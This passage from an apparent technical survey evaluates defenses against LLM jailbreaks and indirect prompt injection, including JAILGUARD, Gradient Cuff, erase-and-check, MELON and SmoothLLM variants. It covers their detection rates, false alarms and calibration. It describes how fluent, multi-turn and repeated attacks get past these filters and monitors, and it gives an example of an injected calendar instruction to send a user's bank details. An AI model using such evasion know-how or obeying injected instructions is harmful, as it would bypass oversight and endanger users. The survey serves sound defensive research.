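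Zhang and colleagues built 18 kinds of mutation, eight for text and ten for images. The character-level text mutations replace, insert or delete short strings or add punctuation. Others replace words with synonyms or translate the prompt into a random language and back. Two "targeted" mutations alter characters five times as often in sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words. Long jailbreak templates tend to repeat the name of an invented character or the rules of a role, and the targeted mutations exploit this repetition. The image mutations flip, rotate or crop the picture, mask a small region, or change colors and sharpness.

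By default, JAILGUARD makes each altered copy of a text with one of three mutations: targeted insertion (52% of the time), punctuation (24%) and translation (24%). For images, it mixes rotation, blur and a reduction in color levels.

Zhang and colleagues collected 4,000 text attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5 and 6,000 ordinary prompts. Half the attacks were jailbreaks and half were hijacking attacks, which insert an instruction that diverts the model from its task, for example by making a spam filter answer "not spam". The table gives detection rates, along with false positive rates calculated from the precision and recall they report.

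| Test | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JAILGUARD, punctuation only | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| JAILGUARD, targeted insertion only | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| JAILGUARD, translation only | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| JAILGUARD, synonyms only | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| JAILGUARD, default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 45.0% | 6.1% |

JAILGUARD detected nearly twice as many attacks as SmoothLLM but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The comparison favors JAILGUARD because SmoothLLM counted as detecting an attack only if its final response contained a refusal, which a spam filter would not be expected to produce whether or not the attack works. When Zhang and colleagues kept SmoothLLM's mutations but compared responses by divergence, detection rates rose to 83–87%, but false alarms rose too.

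On images, with the multimodal model MiniGPT-4 and a threshold of 0.025, the default mixture detected 88.3% of 400 attacks and flagged about 21% of 600 ordinary inputs. The figures for both text and images are probably somewhat too good, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and mixtures using 70% of the data and reported results for all of it.

Adding copies affects JAILGUARD differently from SmoothLLM. Each additional response is another chance for some pair to diverge, so both detections and false alarms increase. On a smaller sample of text prompts, the detection rate of the default mixture rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32. For most mutations, overall accuracy was highest with between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because ordinary answers with the same content differed in wording. JAILGUARD also flags questions that have no stable answer, such as a request to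 suggest names for a friendly chat group, which produces different names each time.

### Measuring how steeply refusal changes

A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a borderline request in one run and answer it in the next. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses this randomness to measure smaller reactions than a single response can show. Its "refusal loss" $\phi(x)$ is the chance that the model does not refuse prompt $x$. The paper estimates this chance with $f(x)$, the share of $N$ responses to the same prompt that contain no refusal phrase.

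The test first rejects the prompt if $f(x)$ is below 0.5, which means the model refuses more often than not. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient of the refusal loss and rejects the prompt if the gradient's length exceeds a threshold. The gradient measures how steeply the chance of refusal changes near the prompt. Plots of the refusal loss showed steeper slopes around malicious prompts than ordinary ones.

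To make changes smaller than a single character, Hu and colleagues perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. They draw $P$ random vectors $u_i$ and add a small multiple $\mu u_i$ to the embedding of every token in the prompt. If $x \oplus \mu u_i$ is the perturbed prompt, the estimate is

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(x\oplus\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

The formula is easier to interpret with the geometry used earlier for images. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, the length of the estimate is approximately

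$$\lVert g(x)\rVert \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{\mu}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(f(x\oplus\mu u_i)-f(x)\big)^2}.$$

The factor in front is the same for every prompt, so the score depends on how much the refusal rate differs between the original prompt and its noisy versions. An ordinary question that the model answers in every run scores zero. A jailbreak that works in all ten runs of the original but in only four to eight of ten runs of the noisy versions gets a high score.

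A high score can also come from chance. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the refusal rates in two batches of ten responses typically differ by about 0.2 even without noise in the embeddings. With so few responses, the second step partly detects prompts the model is undecided about, whether or not the slope around them is steep. The step can still be useful, since a model is rarely undecided about ordinary questions.

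Hu and colleagues used ordinary queries to set the threshold so that the two steps together reject at most a chosen share of them, 5% in the main experiments. They then tested the method on 100 other ordinary queries and six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, PAIR and translation into other languages.

| Model | Test | Jailbreak prompts refused | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
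| Llama 2 | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The first step mostly reflects the model's own refusals, which account for much of the result on Llama 2. The gradient adds more on Vicuna, the less cautious model. With SmoothLLM, Llama 2 refused 76.3% of the jailbreak prompts and Vicuna refused 41.3%.

Another advantage of Gradient Cuff over SmoothLLM is that prompts that pass its test get the model's normal answer. On MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, Llama 2 scored 37.8% with Gradient Cuff and 27.1% with SmoothLLM, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Vicuna scored 46.2% and 30.3%, respectively.

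The operator needs access to the model's embeddings and must generate up to $N(P+1)$ responses, or 110 with the settings used. When the attacker knew about the test and adapted PAIR to it, the share of prompts refused on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Adapted versions of GCG and of TAP, another attack that rewrites prompts, made little difference on that model.

### What each perturbation should destroy

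Each of these tests needs a perturbation that disrupts the attack but leaves an ordinary request intact. Designers have tried several, with different aims.

| Perturbation | Meant to destroy | Meant to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | The exact string an optimized suffix depends on | A request that is readable despite typos |
| Erasing tokens | The entire suffix | The harmful request in front of it |
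| Paraphrase or translation | Gibberish and carefully chosen wording | The meaning of the request |
| Masking and refilling | Individual words the attacker chose | The context from which a model can fill the gaps |
| Noise on embeddings | The precise values an attack depends on | The approximate meaning of each token |

Erasing tokens offers the strongest guarantee. Erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), applies a safety filter to the prompt and to versions with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter judges any of them harmful. Suppose an attacker appends at most 20 tokens to a harmful request. Erasing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20 will at some point leave exactly the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails whatever the suffix was. The guarantee does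 not depend on suffixes being fragile, but it does not help against a fluent jailbreak with no separate suffix to erase.

Checking many versions of a prompt increases the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking 21 versions of a harmless prompt produces a false alarm 19% of the time. Erasing text can also make a harmless question look dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" can become "How do I kill". *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the maximum erased length grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter, and identifies running time as the main limitation. When Hu and colleagues used the protected model itself as the filter, the method rejected almost all ordinary queries.

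Paraphrasing is meant to keep a prompt's meaning and discard everything else. Semantic smoothing does this with several rewritten copies of the prompt. Paraphrasing should work well on gibberish, which has no meaning to preserve, and on attacks that depend on particular phrases. In JAILGUARD's experiments, translating prompts into another language and back detected about 90% of attacks built from human-written templates, on which punctuation changes did poorly. But translation also altered ordinary questions enough to cause the high false positive rate in the earlier table. Paraphrasing cannot remove a harmful request that is part of the prompt's meaning, as in the pupil's play.

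Masking and refilling hides some words and has a language model guess them from the rest. SelfDenoise has the protected model fill in the hidden words before it classifies the text. The refilled text should be more natural than text with character noise. This method is better suited to tasks where many words indicate the same answer, such as judging whether a review is positive, than to questions that depend on one name or number. JAILGUARD inserts the string "[Mask]" into prompts but doesn't refill anything, so its results are not evidence about masking and refilling.

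*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents RESTA, a defense that adds noise to embeddings to choose the opening of the response, a different purpose from Gradient Cuff's. RESTA makes ten noisy versions of the user's prompt. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from each version, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the response. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the unaltered prompt. The design relies on the model's tendency to keep refusing once it has begun to refuse.

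The table compares the defenses on Vicuna. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers Vicuna's answers over stored reference answers. IFEval measures how often Vicuna follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
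| RESTA, strong noise | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM and kept more of the model's usefulness, although it still lost over 40% of the IFEval score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothLLM, which altered 10% of the characters here, twice as many as in Robey and colleagues' comparison with the perplexity filter. When Hase and colleagues used RESTA's token-by-token vote with character noise instead of embedding noise, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time and the AlpacaEval score was 47.5%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the embedding noise.

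### When an unchanged action is suspicious

Preserving the user's request makes sense when the user may be the attacker. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account, also face indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent will read while working for an innocent user. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects these attacks by removing the user's request and checking whether the agent still tries to take the same actions.

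Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's appointments, and one calendar entry contains an instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. If the agent obeys the entry, it would try to send that email even if the user had asked for something else. But if an action serves the user's request, the agent should no longer take it when the request is removed.

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It then compares the tool calls from the two runs, such as "send an email to this address", by turning each into a vector and computing the cosine similarity. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before it carries out the call.

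The second run often acts on an injected instruction sooner, because it has no user request to finish first. MELON therefore stores the second run's tool calls and compares later actions of the original run with all of them. It ignores the text around the calls, which tends to differ between runs even when the action is the same. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete responses instead, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

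MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with 629 attack cases. The table gives averages over four ways of phrasing the injected instruction.

| Model | Attack success without MELON | With MELON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% |

With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 80.4% of the user tasks without MELON and 68.0% with it. Adding a simple defense that repeats the user's request to the agent raised completion with MELON to 76.3%. With both defenses, the attack success rate was 0.32%. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

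The false positive rate was 9.28%, or nine tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are a real security risk. But the user wanted those actions. MELON cannot distinguish a to-do list the user wrote from one an attacker has changed, because the agent's actions come from the list in both cases.

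To support the word "provable" in the paper's title, Zhu and colleagues describe an extension that uses $n$ different neutral prompts and averages the similarities. If ordinary actions have an expected similarity $\mu_B$ below the threshold $\theta$, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2\big).$$

With $\mu_B = 0.3$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.03%. A similar bound holds for missed attacks whose expected similarity is above the threshold. As with SmoothLLM's vote, repetition only makes the already more likely result more certain. For a task such as the to-do list, whose expected similarity is probably above the threshold, more neutral prompts would make a false alarm more likely.

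JAILGUARD also detects injected instructions, but it flags them when small edits make the responses diverge. The same kind of attack can therefore produce output that varies too much when a tester disturbs the injected text and too little when the tester removes the user's request. MELON resembles STRIP in that both make a change so large that the output for a clean input should change too.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the injected instruction worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten others, the agent reused already retrieved information in the original run but fetched it again in the second run, so the tool calls did not match. In the remaining eight, the agent invented either a tool or the information it needed.

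## Where tests on prompts fail

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check work best when the harmful part of a prompt is a short string that they can damage or remove. Fluent jailbreaks, such as the pupil's request for a play, often still work after small edits, so a vote over altered copies changes little.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured how the kind of edit affects attack success. They made ten copies of each prompt, altered 10% of each copy, and compared an attack that produces gibberish suffixes (GCG) with one that writes fluent prompts (PAIR). The table gives attack success rates.

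| Attack | No defense | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95% | 3–10% | 17–26% |
| PAIR | 98% | 72–78% | 50–60% |

Word edits did better than character edits against the fluent prompts, probably because removing or replacing a word can change what a sentence asks for. Some PAIR prompts evidently depend on their exact wording, but others may not. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that, on most models, another set of fluent prompts succeeded about as often with SmoothLLM as without it.

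### An audit of six defenses

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that tested predictions based on this reasoning. For each of six defenses, they wrote down the assumption it relies on and the pattern that should appear if fluent jailbreaks violate that assumption. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the results. They then ran 100 jailbreak prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A safety classifier judged the responses, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

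They expected the attack's success rate under SmoothLLM to be at least as high as without a defense. They expected the same of semantic smoothing, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. In self-denoised smoothing, the model fills in masked words from their context, so it should rebuild a role-play prompt from its fragments. Erase-and-check should give the same result however much text it erases, since no erasure leaves a bare harmful request for the filter to recognize.

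The table gives the attack success rates for single prompts. The last column gives the highest rate among the other four models, which were versions of Gemma, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen.

| Defense | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
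| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

For erase-and-check, the mean was 13.16% whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as predicted. At the 50% setting, it erased 198 tokens on average. The perplexity score never crossed the filter's threshold in 3,000 records, because the jailbreaks were about as fluent as ordinary text.

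Self-denoised smoothing fits the prediction less well. If the model simply rebuilt each attack, Granite's rate should have stayed near 56%, but the rate halved. Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of a role-play's setup to help a weakly protected model refuse.

### How much the audit can show

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so no defense could improve their results, and the averages depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite. SmoothLLM raised the average by 1.84 points, or 11 more successful attacks in 600 conversations, with a rise of 14 points on Phi-4 and a fall of 7 on Granite. These results are good evidence that SmoothLLM offers little protection against these prompts, but weak evidence that it makes models less safe in general.

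Pratap and colleagues claim that SmoothLLM harmed Phi-4. They report a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise from 24% to 38%, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. But this is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Even among the ten comparisons that involve Phi-4 or Granite, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 26% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Granite's fall under self-denoised smoothing, which favors the defense, does pass the corrected threshold.

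The DeepSeek and Gemma results give another reason to doubt the Phi-4 result. As normally defined, erase-and-check and a perplexity filter can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can make a model answer something it would otherwise have refused. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma's from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. A rise from 0 to 11 successes in 100 is unlikely to be chance, so the runs probably differed in some way besides the defense. Whatever caused that rise could also have contributed to the 14 points on Phi-4. Repeating both conditions several times would help settle the question, as would counting how many prompts changed outcome in each direction.

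Nobody had tuned the prompts to get past these defenses, so the refusals are weaker evidence than the failures. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse these same public prompts.

The audit also tested attacks that spread a harmful goal over four messages, each of which could look harmless. With a monitor scoring the conversation after every message, 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek, which had refused every standalone prompt when undefended, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and in 15.1% of the conversations without a successful attack. These figures don't show whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks, because the audit didn't run the same attacks without it. A perturbation test that checks one message at a time would also have difficulty detecting these attacks, because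 the harm lies in the combination of messages.

### When noise weakens a refusal

Pratap and colleagues hypothesize that the rise on Phi-4 occurs because a model may have learned to refuse requests partly by their surface text. Typos change that text but leave the meaning intact, so a model that only just refuses the clean version of a request might answer a noisy one. If so, stronger noise should make the problem worse for such models, but the researchers did not test this.

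Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, had already studied this effect from the attacker's side. They took 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, made 25 randomly altered copies of each, and ran them on 17 models. The alterations affected 5% of the characters or inserted a random string of similar length. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so any variation came from the alterations. The alterations raised the success rate by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points for the safety-trained models Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. The rise for GPT-4o was 3 to 9 points, depending on the alteration.

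These figures don't measure what would happen under SmoothLLM. Vega and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least a set number of the 25 copies got a harmful answer, and that number ranged from one to three depending on the kind of alteration. Suppose a model refuses a request but answers each altered copy with 5% probability, independently of the others.

| Criterion for success | Chance |
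|---|---|
| At least 1 harmful answer in 25 tries | 72% |
| At least 3 harmful answers in 25 tries | 13% |
| More than half of 10 copies | 0.0003% |

Rare failures help an attacker who sees every answer, but a majority vote discards them. For noise to change the vote's result from a refusal to an answer, it must do so in about half the copies or more.

The rise also depended on how the models chose their words. Vega and colleagues let them pick words partly at random, as chatbots normally do, and compared the answers to the altered copies with 25 answers to the unaltered request. In this comparison, the alterations lowered the success rate, with a few exceptions.

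Newer studies of wording appear to contradict each other. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested frontier models and found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning had little effect on average. Most of the differences were not statistically significant after correction, and where they were, the rewording usually made the model safer. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that changing the form of the sentence raised the success rate over ten tries by 15 to 71 percentage points across 16 models.

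The second set of figures uses the worst sentence form for each model, which explains part of the difference. A defense that rewrites prompts at random will mostly see the average effect, while an attacker who can choose the wording can exploit the worst case. Neither study measured the effect of random typos.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives some evidence that surface damage matters less than the hypothesis suggests. Removing alarming words from harmful requests left the refusal rate at 100% in one test and lowered it from 66% to 59% in another. Refusal in these tests depended mainly on what the request was for.

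*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence of backfiring because it tested SmoothLLM itself. One set of fluent prompts succeeded 92% of the time without the defense and 96% to 100% of the time with it. In the same experiment, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to between 48% and 62%. The increase for the fluent prompts is small, and they succeeded so often without the defense that the result is weak evidence about models that usually refuse. An operator can check for the effect by taking harmful requests that the model already refuses, running them through the defense, and counting how many get an answer.

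### Repairing the damaged copies

Lin and colleagues try to avoid sending damaged text to the model at all. Their defense, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, works in four steps.

1. Make several copies of the prompt and alter random characters or words in each.
2. Rewrite each copy as normal text, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarizing it.
3. Run the model on the rewritten copies and take a majority vote on whether it refuses.
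4. If the vote is to refuse, return one of the refusals. Otherwise, answer the original prompt.

The damage should break a fragile suffix, and the rewriting should return the prompt to a form that the model reliably refuses when it is harmful. The rewriting might also restore the attack. Lin and colleagues reply that the damage affects only a few words while the rewriting changes the whole prompt, and they show examples in which the final text differs a lot from the original. Rewriting doesn't help much against fluent attacks, because a good paraphrase preserves them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that having a model paraphrase the prompt caused few refusals of safe requests but also blocked fewer harmful ones.

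The paper's guarantee concerns the vote. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model refuses one processed copy of a harmful prompt. With $N$ copies, the defense refuses with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.89. With two copies, the formula gives a minimum of 1.37, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

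This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Lin and colleagues treat it as a requirement and call the bound tight. The exact calculation used earlier for SmoothLLM gives a 95% success rate with ten copies when $\alpha$ is only 0.70. With two copies, an $\alpha$ of 0.78 is enough, because a tie counts as a refusal. The exact calculation is therefore more useful than the bound for choosing the number of copies.

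Neither calculation guarantees that $\alpha$ will be high enough for a given attack. The paper assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt altered. It calls the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally sets a maximum rate of change, not a minimum. $\alpha$ may hardly rise for a fluent request that survives the changes, and it may fall if noise weakens refusals.

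The experiments are more informative about fluent attacks. In the table, adaptive PAIR attacked the defended model directly, while ordinary PAIR used prompts prepared against the undefended model. The last column is Vicuna's accuracy at following ordinary instructions whose completion a program can check. Both semantic smoothing and disrupt-and-rectify used a small trained network to choose the kind of rewriting.

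| Defense | Vicuna, ordinary PAIR | Vicuna, adaptive PAIR | GPT-3.5, ordinary PAIR | GPT-3.5, adaptive PAIR | Vicuna, instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 56% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 19.3% |

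Disrupt-and-rectify stopped many more attacks than SmoothLLM and reduced Vicuna's usefulness only slightly, partly because in the last step the model answers the original text of an accepted prompt instead of a damaged copy. Most of the protection on Vicuna seems to come from the rewriting, because semantic smoothing protects it almost as well without the initial damage. On GPT-3.5 the damage appears to help more.

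The choice of rewriting also matters. When disrupt-and-rectify picked the kind of rewriting at random, ordinary PAIR succeeded on Vicuna 36% of the time, compared with 20% when a trained network picked it. The network learns from examples of jailbreaks, so its advantage might shrink against attacks unlike those examples.

The adaptive attack was a fairly weak test. It used one method, on models that were already old in 2026. Against semantic smoothing on GPT-3.5, it did slightly worse than the ordinary attack. Knowing the defense shouldn't hurt an attacker, so the search was probably too limited or the sample too small to show what a determined attacker could do.

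### A guarantee for suffixes that sometimes survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra address a narrower problem in SmoothLLM's original guarantee, which assumes that a suffix always fails after $k$ changes. They call a suffix $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if it still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. The chance that one copy disables the attack then satisfies

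$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{at least } k \text{ characters of the suffix change}).$$

Their worked example sets $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, based on the Llama 2 curve described earlier. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defense alters 24 of the 240. At least six of the altered characters fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, but their formula gives 99.5% with only two.

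That figure is only as accurate as the estimate of $\varepsilon$, which is an average over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that each suffix survives in one altered copy out of 20, and then voting almost eliminates the attacks. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives in every copy. Voting would never stop that suffix, so the defended success rate would stay near 5% however many copies the operator made. An operator should therefore measure $\varepsilon$ separately for each suffix by running many altered copies of it.

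Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. Their bound still requires a suffix whose characters can be counted, so it doesn't cover the pupil's request.

### Attackers who adapt or try again

Prompt defenses have done much worse in adaptive evaluations since October 2025 than in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 defenses and got past most of them, including MELON, more than 90% of the time. It didn't test SmoothLLM or its variants, so it gives no success rate for them, but it suggests that the small increases under adaptive PAIR reflect a limit of that attack more than a strength of the defenses.

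An attacker can also keep trying. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that how often a defense stops a single try does not predict how well it holds up against repeated ones. For example, two defenses might each stop 98% of tries. If one always stops the same 98% of requests, repeating a blocked request gains nothing. But an attacker who makes 50 independent tries succeeds 64% of the time if the other defense lets each request through on one try in 50. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that rare failures add up over many tries in open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

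## Setting the threshold and counting the cost

If a service receives a million inputs a day and its test wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, the service blocks or delays about 10,000 harmless inputs a day. The threshold controls this number, and the operator can set the threshold without having seen an attack.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

Calibration takes four steps.

1. Collect clean inputs like those the service will receive, from the same cameras or with the same languages and kinds of request.
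2. Compute the test's score for each one, using the same perturbation and number of copies as in operation.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that the accepted share of them falls on the suspicious side.
4. Measure the false positive rate on other clean inputs, which played no part in setting the threshold.

Suppose high scores are suspicious and the tester has 999 clean inputs. To accept 1% false positives, the tester flags anything above the tenth-highest score. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This works for any distribution of scores, so it doesn't need STRIP's assumption that they follow a normal curve. But a false positive rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 clean inputs, and with only 999 the threshold is the highest score.

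The false-alarm rate in operation can still miss the target. Roth and colleagues aimed for about 1%, but their test flagged between 0.2% and 1.9% of clean images, depending on which of eight networks it protected. That is 2,000 to 19,000 false alarms per million clean images. Confirming a low rate also takes many inputs. If a test flags none of 100 clean inputs, the 95% Wilson score interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. Pratap and colleagues use this interval because it works well for rates near zero.

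A sample taken from live traffic may contain a few attacks. One triggered image among 999 clean ones moves a 1% threshold by only one place in the ranking of scores. BackdoorBench's version of STRIP is more fragile because it uses the lowest and highest scores in the sample as thresholds. A single triggered image's score could become the lower threshold and let many of the other triggered images through.

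### Thresholds on one side or both

Most tests have a one-sided threshold. STRIP flags low scores, and JAILGUARD flags high ones. A two-sided threshold, like BackdoorBench's, flags both extremes, which helps when the tester doesn't know whether an attack will raise or lower the score.

The drawback is that the tester has to divide the accepted false alarms between the two ends, which makes each threshold stricter. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with a heart-shaped trigger on handwritten digits, a one-sided threshold of 0.0235 bits gave 1% false positives and missed no triggered images. If half of that 1% went to the upper end, the lower threshold would fall to 0.0057 bits and STRIP would miss 1.5%. On CIFAR-10 the change would cause no extra misses, because the clean and triggered scores were so far apart. For the recurrent network that sorted consumer complaints, the share of missed triggers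 would rise from 19.6% to 36.9%.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a million inputs contain 100 attacks, and a test has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test catches 99 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about one in a hundred. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are attacks, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

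$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%. Confirming that rate with the Wilson interval would take about 38,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

Whether 10,000 false alarms matter depends on what follows an alarm. Running a slower automatic check on 1% of inputs adds little computation, but a person who spends one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours. Running a second test on the flagged inputs, with the same rates and independent errors, would leave 98 attacks and only 100 false alarms. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the model's output for an ambiguous photograph will probably change under any mild perturbation.

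This problem is easy to miss when a test set contains many attacks. Attacks made up 40% of the text prompts used to test JAILGUARD, and about 81% of its alarms were correct. Zhang and colleagues included more harmless prompts than attacks to imitate real traffic, but attacks probably make up far less than 40% of prompts in most services. If a million prompts included 100 attacks, JAILGUARD would catch 86 of them at the same error rates and raise about 138,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real.

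Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose the threshold for the same reason. JAILGUARD's accuracy on text was highest with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05, but that range depends on the share of attacks among the inputs. When only 100 inputs in a million are attacks, a test that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, while the test that catches 99 of them is 99% accurate.

A monitor's alarms can be less accurate than flagging conversations at random. Pratap and colleagues audited a conversation monitor and found that only 36.9% of its alarms came in conversations that ended in a jailbreak, while 42.1% of all the conversations ended that way. Every conversation in the audit was an attempted attack, so the false alarms did not affect ordinary users.

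### Sampling error

A score from a few copies is only an estimate. If a label changes with probability $p$, the share of changed labels in $N$ copies has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If the true flip rate is 0.9 and the tester uses ten copies, the standard error is about 0.095, so the tester could easily observe 0.8 or 1.0. With 100 copies, the standard error is 0.03.

Suppose a test flags an image when at least eight of ten copies change label. It will miss an image with a true flip rate of 0.9 about 7% of the time and flag one with a true rate of 0.5 about 5% of the time. With 100 copies and a cutoff of 80, each error happens less than 0.1% of the time.

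The number of copies can also bias the scores. Entropy estimates from few copies are too low on average, so a backdoor test calibrated with 250 copies, the number Grosse and colleagues used, would flag too many clean images if run with ten. With JAILGUARD, using more copies can cause false alarms instead. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether Antarctica lies at the North or South Pole, over 70% of the altered copies got nearly the same reply, but with more copies a few differently worded answers pushed the divergence to 0.11, above the threshold of 0.02.

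Sampling error also limits the conclusions a vote can support. If an outcome has probability $p$, all $N$ copies give it with probability $p^N$. When the vote is unanimous, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for $p$ is therefore $0.025^{1/N}$, the value at which $p^N$ equals 2.5%.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the outcome's probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.541 |
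| 7 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.692 |

As Pratap and colleagues point out, the bound exceeds one half only with six or more copies. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row 3.1% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance at this level, but six times in a row only 1.6% of the time. With ten copies, the bound is 0.555 if one copy disagrees with the majority and 0.444 if two do. Even a high bound only predicts how the model would respond to more copies of the same input, not whether the response is right.

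Extra copies add little time when the hardware can process them together. Gao and colleagues needed 6.1 milliseconds to make and classify ten blends of a traffic sign, compared with 4.6 milliseconds to classify one image normally. The overhead is larger for language models. JAILGUARD's eight copies used up to 4,000 tokens and cost about one cent per prompt at GPT-3.5 prices. Checking a million prompts would cost about $10,000, or more than $100 for each of the 86 attacks caught in the earlier example.

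### Choosing the size of the perturbation

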